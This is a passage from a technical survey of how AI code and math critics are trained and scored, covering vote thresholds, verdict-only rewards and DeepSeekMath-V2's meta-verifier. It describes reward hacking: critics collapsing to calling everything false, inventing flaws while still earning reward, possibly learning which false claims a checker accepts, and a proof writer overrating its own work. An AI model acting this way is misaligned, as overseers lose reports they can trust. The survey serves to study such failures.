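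In the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, 100 of which contain a bug, such a critic would flag all 900 clean changes. Even if it caught every bug, only 10% of its flagged changes would contain one.

CriticGPT's main evaluation could not reveal this weakness because it used only flawed programs. The test on "flawless" answers could not reveal it either, because it used the critic without the search.

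A small change would lift the restriction. The search could include an empty critique among the candidates, with its own reward-model score and no highlights, and return it if it scored higher than the other 28. But the choice would then depend on a reward model trained on little correct code, and any positive modifier would favour critiques with highlights over the empty one.

In newer tools, "no issues" is a normal result. According to Anthropic's documentation, its pull request tool, Code Review, runs several agents that each look for a different class of issue, then checks their findings against the code's actual behaviour. If it finds nothing, it marks the pull request as having no detected issues.

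### Counting votes over several passes

Another way to control how much a critic reports is to run it several times and keep only the complaints that recur. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this in Bugbot, its pull request reviewer, released in July 2025. According to *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026), Bugbot originally made eight passes over the diff (the changed code), each with the changes in a different random order, and grouped similar reports. It dropped any bug that only one pass had found. It then removed unwanted categories, such as compiler warnings, and had another model check the remaining reports for false positives.

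Kaplan calls the filter "majority voting", but as he describes it, two of eight passes were enough to keep a bug. A simple calculation shows that the difference matters. Suppose each pass reports a given complaint with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

| Complaint | Chance in one pass | At least 1 of 8 | At least 2 of 8 | At least 5 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random invention | 5% | 34% | 6% | under 0.01% |
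| Real bug, hard to spot | 20% | 83% | 50% | 1% |
| Real bug, easier to spot | 50% | 99.6% | 96% | 36% |
| False claim that most passes make | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

Requiring two votes removes most random inventions and keeps nearly all the easier bugs. Requiring a true majority would remove almost every random invention, but it would also lose most of the real bugs in the table. The number of votes required therefore works much like the length modifier, and developers can change it without retraining. Unlike FSBS, voting can also produce a report with no bugs. Bugbot flagged an average of 0.4 bugs per run at launch, so at least 60% of runs must have reported none.

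DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a stricter rule. It accepts a proof only if every pass accepts it, so a single invented flaw is enough to reject the proof.

No threshold in the table removes the false claim in the last row. If a piece of code misleads the model in the same way on every pass, the passes agree on the same mistake. Shuffling the diff helps only with mistakes that depend on the order of the changes. If a fraction s of correct programs misleads every pass, the false-alarm rate cannot fall below s, however many passes there are. In Mahmud's test on chip designs, five votes were identical on 93–94% of items, which suggests that s can be large.

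*Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) measured both effects with solutions to simple linear equations. Some correct solutions took the usual steps, while others took valid but unusual ones, such as doubling both sides of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10 before solving. The models judged whether every step was valid, first by giving one fixed answer and then by majority vote over seven samples. The table shows the share of correct solutions that two of the models accepted.

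| Correct solutions | GPT-OSS 20B, one answer | GPT-OSS 20B, seven votes | Qwen3-14B, one answer | Qwen3-14B, seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual steps | 98.3% | 100% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Unusual steps | 24.4% | 18.6% | 16.1% | 18.3% |

Voting removed the few false alarms on familiar solutions, but more than 80% of the unfamiliar ones were still rejected. Training had a much larger effect. After Mazdarani and Toxtli fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on labelled solutions with explanations, it accepted 94.7% of the unfamiliar correct solutions without voting. But its accuracy on solutions that contained an invalid step and still reached the right answer, which it should have rejected, fell from 72.0% to 56.7%. Some of the gain therefore came from accepting more unfamiliar work whether or not it was sound.

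Using models from different companies doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge which of two replies is better, found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. The paper recommends using a small set of trusted examples to choose between a majority vote and methods that give less weight to agreement among judges with correlated errors.

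Shared errors can also change the best threshold. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In the fitted model, positively correlated errors keep the error rate from approaching zero as the committee grows. They can also change which threshold does the least harm when wrongly accepting work and wrongly rejecting it are not equally harmful. A team that relies on a calculation like the one above, which assumes independent errors, could therefore choose the wrong number of votes.

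Several passes can also find more bugs if a model merges their reports instead of counting how many passes report each bug. In *SWR-Bench*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025) had a model combine several reviews of the same pull request, keeping the points it judged valid and discarding the rest, which raised F1 by up to 43.67%. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), using three reviewers instead of one found more key bugs but also produced more false alarms, which a separate validator then reduced. A merging model can keep a real bug that only one pass found, which Bugbot's vote would have dropped, but it has to judge for itself whether the bug is real.

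### What Bugbot does now

Cursor also used prompts to change how much its critic reports. In autumn 2025 it replaced the fixed sequence of passes with a single agent that, Kaplan writes, reads the diff, calls tools and decides where to look more closely. He does not mention any vote in the new design. The earlier versions had needed restraining to avoid false positives, but the agent was at first too cautious, so the team rewrote its prompts to make it investigate every suspicious pattern and lean towards reporting.

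Cursor now lets customers set Bugbot's effort level themselves. *Bugbot Effort Levels* reports that Bugbot finds an average of 0.7 bugs per run at default effort and 0.95 at high effort, which gives it more time to reason. Developers fix over 79% of the default findings before merging, but Cursor gives no such figure for high effort. If high effort keeps all the default findings, the share fixed could range from about 58%, if developers fix none of the extra ones, to about 85%, if they fix them all. It is therefore unclear whether the setting improves the critic's judgement or mainly makes it report more.

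Bugbot also turns developers' reactions and replies into rules for later reviews, as Zhao describes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. Smale, Volkov and Zhao (2026) report in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* that Bugbot now runs on Composer 2.5, a model Cursor trained itself, and finds 10% more bugs per review. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed it Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

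Cursor judges most of these changes by the resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that developers fix before merging. A language model determines whether each bug was fixed. The rate rose from 52% at launch to about 78% in Zhao's comparison of review tools on public code. Zhao treats the unresolved reports as false positives, but developers sometimes ignore real bugs or change correct code because a reviewer complained. The rate also leaves out every review in which Bugbot reported nothing, so it doesn't measure how many of those reviews were right.

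## Mirror-Critique and other mathematics critics rewarded for the right verdict

Cursor can't easily tell how many of Bugbot's silent reviews were right, because nobody knows for certain which code changes are free of bugs. Mathematics problems with known final answers avoid this difficulty, because a program can label each model-written solution right or wrong by checking its final answer. The critic judges the solution without seeing the label and earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. It therefore earns as much for accepting a correct solution as for rejecting a wrong one, and nothing for a false alarm.

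### How Mirror-Critique trains a critic

Mirror-Critique, the method in *Critique to Verify*, uses this reward to train critics that help choose among many solutions to the same problem. The critics start from the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models from Alibaba. Training has five steps.

1. Train a solver with GRPO on problems with known answers, and save the solutions it writes along the way.
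2. Show a small general model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a problem, a saved solution and a correct reference solution. Ask for a numbered analysis that never mentions the reference and ends with "True" if the final answer is right or "False" if it is wrong.
3. Discard every critique with the wrong verdict.
4. Fine-tune the base model to write the remaining critiques without seeing the reference.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, sampling 16 critiques per solution and rewarding each for its verdict alone.

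A small model is enough to produce the data, because comparing a solution with the reference can reveal a mistake that the model might not find unaided. Step 4 is needed because the base model hardly ever wrote a usable critique and often just repeated its instructions or the solution, so reinforcement learning alone would have had almost nothing to reward.

### Why the critic came to call everything false

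The saved solutions contained more wrong answers than right ones. Until the team balanced the two kinds, reinforcement learning quickly pushed the critic towards calling every solution false.

Suppose 80% of the solutions are wrong. A critic that always answers "false" gets an average reward of 0.8, while one that reads carefully and is right 75% of the time on both correct and incorrect solutions gets 0.75. If half the solutions are wrong, the careful critic still gets 0.75, but the one that always answers "false" gets only 0.5.

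GRPO doesn't prevent this, even though it compares critiques only with others of the same solution. Each group's update favours the correct verdict, so with 80% wrong solutions, four groups push towards "false" for every one that pushes towards "true". A critic that can't yet tell the solutions apart will learn a general preference for "false". Once all 16 critiques of a right solution say "false", they all earn 0, so the group provides no signal to correct the mistake.

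Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions stopped the collapse. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains models to check answers to scientific questions, balances its data for the same reason. *CoVerRL* gives a theoretical argument that balanced training is a form of preference optimization, in which a model learns to rate a right answer above a wrong one.

Balancing also changes how much evidence the critic needs to accept a solution. If 80% of the training solutions are wrong, the odds against a solution are 4:1 before the critic reads it, so "true" is the better bet only when the evidence favours it by more than 4:1. With balanced data, any evidence in its favour is enough. But a critic trained on balanced data learns to expect errors in half of what it reads, so it will probably reject too much if only 10% of the work it later reviews is flawed.

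For the reinforcement-learning stage, Mirror-Critique also kept only problems that the solver got right less than 60% of the time, to give more weight to correct solutions that most of the solver's attempts contradict. This probably removed a shortcut too, because with easy problems in the set, the critic could have earned reward by accepting solutions to problems that looked easy.

### Small gains over a majority vote

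To test the critics, the team had a solver write 16 solutions per problem and the critic write 16 critiques of each solution, or 256 critiques per problem. Each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, with a weight of 0.15 plus the share of its critiques whose verdict is "true". Suppose 12 solutions give a wrong answer and 10% of their critiques have the verdict "true", while four give the right answer and 70% of theirs do. The wrong answer gets 12 × 0.25 = 3.0 and the right one gets 4 × 0.85 = 3.4, so the right answer wins even though fewer solutions gave it.

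The table shows accuracy on five mathematics test sets combined.

| How the answer was chosen | 1.5B solver | 7B solver |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, on average | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Majority vote over 16 solutions | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Critic after supervised training only | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

The final critics beat a plain majority vote by 2.5 and 1.2 points, or roughly 39 and 19 more problems solved out of about 1,560. A critic can improve on the vote only when the vote picks a wrong answer and at least one of the 16 solutions is right. Supervised training alone gave the smaller solver no gain, so its improvement came from the reinforcement-learning stage.

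The critic was more useful for deciding when to give no answer. The team scored a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0, and had the system abstain if fewer than 20% of the critiques of its chosen answer accepted it. With the 1.5B solver, the system scored 32.7, against 11.4 for majority voting, which never abstains. If the system had never abstained, its 58.2% accuracy would have given a score of 16.4. Abstaining added the other 16.3 points because the system withheld more wrong answers than right ones. With the 7B solver, abstaining added only 5.3 points.

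### Naming the first wrong step

It is easier to guess whether a solution is correct than to guess where it goes wrong. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to check a solution step by step and return the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there was none. The critic received a reward of 1 for the right number and 0 for anything else.

Under this reward, a critic that strongly suspects an error but can't find it does better to call the solution correct. Suppose a solution is 70% likely to contain an error, and the critic has a 40% chance of locating it if it exists. Naming a step earns 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 on average, while returning −1 (no error) earns 0.30. In general, if the solution is flawed with probability p and the critic can locate an existing error with probability l, naming a step earns more only when p · l > 1 − p.

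Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose critiques mostly repeated the solution's own reasoning. For supervised training, they used solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labelled each step. A 72-billion-parameter model criticised each step, then wrote a second critique that either checked the step by another method or criticised the first critique. The team kept a solution only if the second judgement of every step matched the human label. In the kept solutions, the second critiques had corrected 738 false alarms and 565 missed errors. The team merged each pair of critiques into one, giving about 4,500 training examples.

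For reinforcement learning, they used either 40,700 examples from PRM800K or 14,200 that they labelled automatically. To label a step, they cut the solution off after it and had a model finish the problem several times. They labelled a step as the first wrong one if every continuation from it failed and more than half of the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. They gave a solution with the right answer the label −1 only if more than half of the continuations from every step succeeded.

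### Why ProcessBench uses a harmonic mean

Researchers usually test such critics on *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,400 solutions labelled by experts with doctoral-level training. At least three experts had to agree on the first wrong step or that there was none, and the team discarded about 30% of solutions because too few experts agreed. The experts marked only the first error because later steps may follow validly from a wrong value, and it is debatable whether such steps are correct.

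Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy separately on flawed and on correct solutions, then combine the two figures in a harmonic mean, which they call F1:

F1 = 2 · A_flawed · A_correct / (A_flawed + A_correct)

A critic that is right on 90% of one kind of solution and 10% of the other has a harmonic mean of 18%, although its ordinary average is 50%. A critic that always returns −1 scores zero, as does one that flags everything. Yang and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which located the error in only 4.8% of flawed solutions to olympiad problems but accepted 85.8% of correct ones. Its ordinary average would be 45%, but its harmonic mean is about 9%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still reports the harmonic mean for a model that estimates whether a solution remains valid after each step.

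The score is still a poor guide to how often a reader will meet a false alarm. A critic that is 60% accurate on both flawed and correct solutions scores 60%, and so does one that is 45% accurate on flawed solutions and 90% accurate on correct ones. If each reviews 1,000 solutions, of which 100 are flawed, the first correctly locates 60 errors and raises 360 false alarms, while the second locates 45 errors and raises 90 false alarms.

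### DeepCritic's scores and its false alarms

DeepCritic's average F1 over six test sets rose from 34.1% before training to 54.1% after supervised training and 67.1% after reinforcement learning on PRM800K. The test sets include grade-school problems from GSM8K and much harder ones from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

| Critic | GSM8K: flawed / correct | OlympiadBench: flawed / correct | Omni-MATH: flawed / correct |
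|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0% / 82.4% | 15.0% / 86.4% | 15.4% / 80.9% |
| After supervised training | 43.5% / 92.7% | 32.8% / 76.7% | 30.2% / 75.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.9% / 94.3% | 52.3% / 72.9% | 48.0% / 71.0% |

On grade-school problems, the trained critic found more errors and raised fewer false alarms. On OlympiadBench, its F1 rose from 25.5% to 60.9%, but the share of correct solutions it rejected doubled from 13.6% to 27.1%. It still became better at telling flawed solutions from correct ones. Before training, it located the error in a flawed solution about as often as it rejected a correct one, and after training, it located errors at nearly twice the rate at which it rejected correct solutions. For a reader who mainly wants correct work accepted, the untrained critic would still be preferable on olympiad problems.

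The mix of training data may be part of the reason. In PRM800K's test set, 78% of the solutions are flawed, and if the training data had a similar share, the reward would have favoured reporting errors. Taking a majority vote over eight critiques helped little. It reduced false alarms on OlympiadBench only to 24.8% and increased them slightly on Omni-MATH, from 29.0% to 31.1%.

Yang and colleagues also had the solver, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revise its answers to 500 problems using the critic's critiques. With the untrained critic, 0.8% of answers went from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong. With the trained critic, the figures were 4.6% and 1.4%.

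### Learning to judge steps from the final verdict

In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) tried to train a step-level critic without using step labels in the reward, because such labels are expensive. A single 1.5-billion-parameter model solves a problem and, after each step, writes a brief comment and marks the step correct or incorrect. It first learned the format from 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5. In reinforcement learning, its critique reward depended only on whether it marked the final answer correctly, but the update applied to all the critiques in the solution. The team expected this to improve its judgements of earlier steps, because misjudging those steps would tend to lead to a wrong final mark.

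To measure the effect, they compared this model with one trained by reinforcement learning without the critique reward. GPT-5-mini judged which steps were really wrong. The percentages are averages over five test sets, except in the last row, which is calculated from the average counts.

| | Without critique reward | With critique reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 31.6% | 57.3% |
| Correct steps accepted | 93.9% | 85.1% |
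| All steps flagged | 11% | 23% |
| Flagged steps that were wrong | 57% | 49% |

The critic flagged 23% of steps, against a true share of 19%, which Xu and colleagues cite as evidence that it had not exploited the reward. The figures show that the critic did not give every step the same verdict, but a critic could flag the right number of steps and still pick the wrong ones. About half of this critic's flags fell on steps that GPT-5-mini labelled correct. Training raised recall substantially and lowered precision.

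The true share is uncertain. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, GPT-5-mini judged 19.2% of the steps wrong, while Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, judged 10.1% wrong. The critic's F1 was nearly the same with either judge, at 71.0% with GPT-5-mini and 71.4% with Claude, but its precision differed greatly. The published rates imply that 48% of its flags on these problems were real according to GPT-5-mini, but about 27% according to Claude. These results also come from one small model and a single training run.

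The pattern was similar for final answers, which don't need an AI judge. Adding the critique reward raised the share of wrong answers the critic rejected from 21.2% to 42.6%, but lowered the share of right answers it accepted from 95.7% to 89.8%.

### Invented reasons and flawed derivations

Mirror-Critique kept only critiques with the right verdict in its supervised data. When people checked samples of 30 critiques, only 77–80% had accurate content, even though the model that wrote them had been given a correct solution. A critic that has no correct solution to consult and is rewarded only for its verdict has at least as much opportunity to invent a reason for it.

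A critique the paper presents as an example contains such an error. The problem asks for the smallest number of games among 16 teams such that, in any group of three, at least two have played each other. The critique rightly rejects the answer 65 and gives the correct one, 56. But its first step, which restates the goal in terms of graph theory, wrongly forbids any three teams from all having played each other. The correct 56-game schedule contains many such groups of three. Neither the filter in step 3 nor the verdict reward can detect the mistake.

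The label can also be misleading, because a solution may reach the right answer through a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues' experts found errors in 3.5% of solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (a set of competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Wang and colleagues found such cases extremely rare on 500 problems from MATH, but they tested other models and had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the reasoning. The rate therefore depends on the solver and the judge as well as the difficulty of the problems.

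Mirror-Critique's reward treats all these solutions as correct. If a critique finds the real error in one and concludes "false", the filter discards it from the supervised data. In reinforcement learning, that critique gets a reward of 0, while one that misses the error gets 1. On problems as hard as those in Omni-MATH, the reward could therefore teach a critic to ignore real errors in about half of the solutions it is supposed to accept. DeepCritic avoids this by using human labels for each step, but it doesn't check whether the critic's explanation of the error is true. DeepSeekMath-V2 has critics grade the whole proof and uses a second model to check whether the flaws they report exist.

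## DeepSeekMath-V2: a second model that checks whether reported flaws exist

Many proofs don't end in a number that a program could compare with a known answer, so someone has to read a proof to label it. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had mathematicians score proofs and trained a critic to predict the scores. The critic then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs, so that model could lose reward for a correct proof if the critic invented a flaw. The critic's own reward at first didn't discourage it from inventing flaws in proofs that really were flawed, so the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge the reasons the critic gave for its scores.

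### A reward that ignores the reasons

The team took 17,503 problems from an online collection of contests, favouring olympiads and questions that explicitly ask for a proof. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or critical gap 0.

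The critic reads the problem and the proof without a reference solution, summarises any flaws and gives one of the three scores. Its first reward was:

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

Here s′ is the critic's score and s is the expert's. R_format is 1 if the response contains certain fixed phrases and a score in the right place, and 0 otherwise. A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof the expert scored 1 gets a reward of 0.5, and one that gives it 0 gets a reward of 0.

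The formula does not depend on which flaws the critic reports, so, as Shao and colleagues point out, a critic can invent flaws in a flawed proof and still earn full marks. On a correct proof, the formula does discourage inventing flaws, because a critic that reports a flaw will normally also give the proof a lower score.

### What the meta-verifier rates

To get data on the reasons, experts rated the first critic's critiques. A critique gets 0 if all the flaws it reports are unfounded, and 0.5 if only some are. If all the flaws are real, it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or the score it gives the proof doesn't fit those flaws. A critique that calls the proof flawless also gets 1, even if the proof has obvious errors, because the rules cover only reported flaws.

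The team trained the meta-verifier to predict these ratings, then multiplied its rating into the critic's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_score is the old term, 1 − |s′ − s|, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's rating of the critique. In this final stage, the critic also learned to rate critiques.

The meta-verifier's training has the same loophole as the critic's. The meta-verifier summarises what is wrong with a critique before rating it, but its reward depends only on the format and the rating, so it can reject a bad critique for a made-up reason and still be rewarded. This matters less than it did for the critic, because only the rating enters the critic's reward, but the meta-verifier's explanations can't be assumed correct even when its ratings are.

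### One proof under both rewards

A model is asked to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive integer n. It writes that n³ − n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1), that at least one of three consecutive integers is even, and that the product is therefore divisible by 6. This argument establishes divisibility by 2 but doesn't address divisibility by 3. Suppose the experts treat this as an omitted detail and score the proof 0.5. The table shows what five critiques would earn if the meta-verifier applied its rules correctly.

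| Critique | Score it gives | First reward | Rating of the critique | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shows divisibility by 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both complaints | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing shows divisibility by 3, which is fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward for the invented complaint about the factorisation drops from 1 to 0. If the proof had included the missing line about 3, the experts would have scored it 1. A critique that reported no flaws and also gave the proof a 1 would then earn 1 under both rewards. The complaint about the factorisation, with a score of 0.5, would earn 0.5 under the first reward and 0 under the second.

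In GRPO, the change can reverse the direction of an update. In the earlier group of eight critiques, three named a proof's real gap and three invented one. Suppose that the proof deserves 0 and the other two critiques found no flaws. Under the first reward, the six critiques that give the proof 0 each have an advantage of +0.58. Under the new reward, the three accurate critiques have +1.29, while the three that invented a gap have −0.77, the same as the two that missed the flaw.

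The new reward also makes the critic more reluctant to report flaws. Suppose a proof has probability f of being flawed, and the critic names the real flaw with probability l if there is one. Under the first reward, reporting a flaw pays when f is above 50%. Under the new reward, reporting a minor flaw earns f · l on average, while a clean verdict earns 1 − f/2, because missing a minor flaw still earns half. Reporting therefore pays when:

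f > 1 / (l + 0.5)

If the possible flaw is fatal, a clean verdict earns only 1 − f, and the rule for reporting the flaw is the same as DeepCritic's, f · l > 1 − f. With l at 0.9, the critic's estimated probability that the proof is flawed has to exceed 71% for reporting a minor flaw to be the better choice, and 53% for a fatal one. With l at 0.5, reporting a minor flaw never earns more than a clean verdict. This should reduce complaints about imagined gaps in correct proofs, but it also gives the critic an incentive not to report real omissions, such as the missing factor of 3, when it can't identify exactly what is missing.

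### From 0.85 to 0.96

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the critic's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after the team added the meta-verifier to the reward. The critic predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. Shao and colleagues present the higher rating as a gain in faithfulness.

However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the critic had just been trained to earn high ratings from it. The average could rise because the critic learned to report only real flaws or because it learned which false claims the meta-verifier accepts. The meta-verifier had also been trained on an earlier critic's critiques, so it may be less reliable on the final critic's style. The team already had experts rating critiques, and having them rate the final critic's critiques too would have separated these explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison.

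The averages don't give the rate of invented flaws either. A critique loses a full point if all its reported flaws are invented, but only half a point for one invented flaw among real ones or for a score that doesn't fit. The share of critiques with any of these problems therefore fell from between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%. Clean verdicts automatically get a rating of 1, so the share was higher among critiques that reported flaws. A critic could also raise its average by giving more clean verdicts, but a large shift would probably have made its score predictions worse, and they didn't get worse.

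The competition results offer some independent evidence. In the runs that used the most compute, the final model wrote proofs and critiqued each one 64 times. It revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 critiques. Experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and judged that they fully solved 20 of the 24 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 critiques. If each critique of a correct proof had an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the proof would pass all 64 only about 4% of the time.

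So the model can repeatedly accept hard proofs that experts also accept. But the search considered many candidates per problem and favoured those with the fewest reported flaws. The results don't show how many other correct proofs the model rejected.

### The same check on the proof writer

Shao and colleagues also used the rating to train the model that writes proofs. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the critic easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of its reward on the critic's score for the proof and 24% on the critic's rating of the self-assessment.

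The writer earns 1 for a correct proof with a clean self-assessment, but 0.76 if it invents a minor flaw in that proof. If the proof is fatally flawed, the writer earns 0.24 for admitting the real flaw and nothing for claiming success. The incentive to admit minor flaws is weaker, since admitting one earns 0.62 and claiming success earns 0.50. These figures assume that the critic scores the proof correctly. If the critic invents a flaw, an honest writer loses reward for defending sound work.

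### Labelling new proofs without people

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. The team first showed experts several critiques of each proof to point out possible problems, and later replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a proof.
2. For every critique that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes m separate assessments. The critique counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
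3. If at least k critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no critique yields a legitimate flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to experts.

The meta-verifier rates each critique as a whole, so a critique with several complaints passes or fails as one unit.

Suppose n is 16, m is 5 and k is 2, and four of the 16 critiques of a correct proof each invent a minor flaw. Suppose also that the meta-verifier wrongly confirms an invented flaw in 20% of its assessments. If the assessments are independent, each invented flaw has a 6% chance of passing the majority vote. The proof then gets the correct label of 1 in 79% of cases and a wrong label in about 2%. In the other 19%, exactly one invented flaw passes, and the proof goes to an expert or is discarded. Without the meta-verifier, the four critiques would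 agree on a score of 0.5, and the proof would always get the wrong label.

Missed flaws are a bigger problem. If each critique has a 20% chance of finding a proof's only flaw, all 16 will miss it about 3% of the time. But if the critic can't detect that kind of flaw at all, extra critiques won't help, and every proof that contains only such flaws gets a label of 1. The next round of training then rewards the critic for judging these proofs correct and penalises it for reporting the error.

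This procedure replaced human annotation entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with expert judgement in quality checks, but they give no figures. It would be especially useful to know how often experts found a flaw in proofs labelled 1, because those labels depend on the critic having found nothing.

### Why a stated flaw is easier to check than to find

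The procedure relies on an observation Shao and colleagues made during the annotation work, that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one from scratch. They also found that models learn to review flaws from fewer examples. A critic has to check every step for any way it might fail, but the meta-verifier only has to test the reported flaw. To check the complaint about factorisation, it only has to multiply out (n − 1)n(n + 1).

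This advantage shrinks when the complaint is false and the step is hard. If a critic claims that an inequality in a proof is wrong, one counterexample confirms the claim, but dismissing it requires showing that the inequality holds for every permitted value. That may require the argument that the proof left out. Invented flaws may therefore be hardest for a meta-verifier to dismiss when the proof is correct but terse.

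Other complaints depend on how much detail a proof needs. Under DeepSeek's rules, a proof that cites a result from a paper must still prove it, so a complaint about a missing proof can be valid even if most mathematicians would consider it a nitpick. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied critics on undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs. It was too strict in 94 of those cases, often treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. A second model with the same standards would probably confirm many of these complaints.

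Skill at writing proofs doesn't prevent this. On 31 doctoral-level problems, models that wrote better proofs were usually better at rejecting flawed ones, but tended to accept fewer valid ones. GPT-5.5 wrote the most correct proofs but accepted only 53% of the valid ones it reviewed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was much weaker at writing proofs and accepted 99% of the valid ones, but it also accepted most of the flawed ones.

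### Checking reasons against expert notes

Kong and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by giving their meta-verifier expert notes on each proof, which identify the first fatal error and any minor errors before it, with an explanation. They instructed the meta-verifier, an open model called gpt-oss-120b, to compare each critique with these notes and not to grade the proof again. Its assessments agreed with those of experts 96.7% of the time. However, someone has to annotate every proof, and if the annotator misses a real flaw, a critique that reports it is counted as making a false claim.

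The team used the notes to test 11 models on 888 proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the notes. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore came with inadequate reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 70.6% to 55.8%.

In training, a critique of a flawed proof scored 1 if it fully matched the notes, 0.75 if it found the main error but had some omissions or minor false claims, 0.5 if it correctly rejected the proof but gave poor reasons, and 0 if its verdict was wrong. A critique of a correct proof scored 1 if it judged the proof correct and 0 if it raised any substantive complaint.

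The AdvancedMathBench reward is more lenient than DeepSeek's, which gives 0 to a critique whose reported flaws are all invented. Suppose a critic suspects an error but has no idea where it is. Under DeepSeek's reward, it does better to call the proof correct, which pushes it towards missing flaws. Under the AdvancedMathBench reward, rejecting the proof with an invented reason earns 0.5 if the proof really is flawed. The critic therefore does better to reject once it is more than 67% sure of a flaw, which pushes it towards making up a reason.

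Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter critic and added one component at a time. Unlike DeepSeek's critic, it could read a reference solution. The table gives its results on 94 held-out proofs.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward that also covers the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
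| With more annotated, error-prone proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| With all eight passes required to accept | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Compared with rewarding verdicts alone, also rewarding reasons raised the rejection rate for flawed proofs by 4.8 points, or fewer than five proofs in a set of 94, and barely changed the acceptance rate for valid ones. The new reward was meant to make the reasons more truthful, but the table covers only verdicts, so it can't show whether that happened.

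The data made a much larger difference to false alarms. Experts had mostly annotated difficult cases, many of them flawed, and training on more of these lowered the share of valid proofs accepted to 56.8%. The team then had models repair flawed proofs by following the experts' corrections, and kept about 1,200 repairs that strong models accepted. This reverses CriticGPT's method by turning flawed work into correct work. The share of valid proofs accepted then rose by almost 25 percentage points, while the share of flawed proofs rejected fell by less than three.

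In the last row, the critic reviews each proof eight times, and a proof must pass every review to be accepted. If each review had an independent 18.6% chance of rejecting any valid proof, only 19% of valid proofs would pass all eight. In fact 79.4% did, so the false alarms must be concentrated on a minority of proofs that the critic rejects repeatedly.

### Marked regions instead of written reasons

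In some tasks, a program can check part of a critic's reasons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to judge whether an image matches its prompt in *OmniVerifier-M1*. One version explained the mismatch in words, and a language model compared the explanation with a reference. The other drew a box around the faulty region. Its reward was the area where this box overlapped the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. For example, two equal squares that overlap by half give a reward of one third.

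Zhang and colleagues conclude that boxes beat written explanations, but their results are almost identical. On a benchmark of such judgements, one model scored 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with words, and another scored 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with words. The advantage of boxes is mainly practical, since training steps took about a fifth less time and there was no judge model whose mistakes the critic could exploit. However, a box doesn't specify the flaw, so a critic that marks a six-fingered hand but criticises its colour would still earn the full reward.

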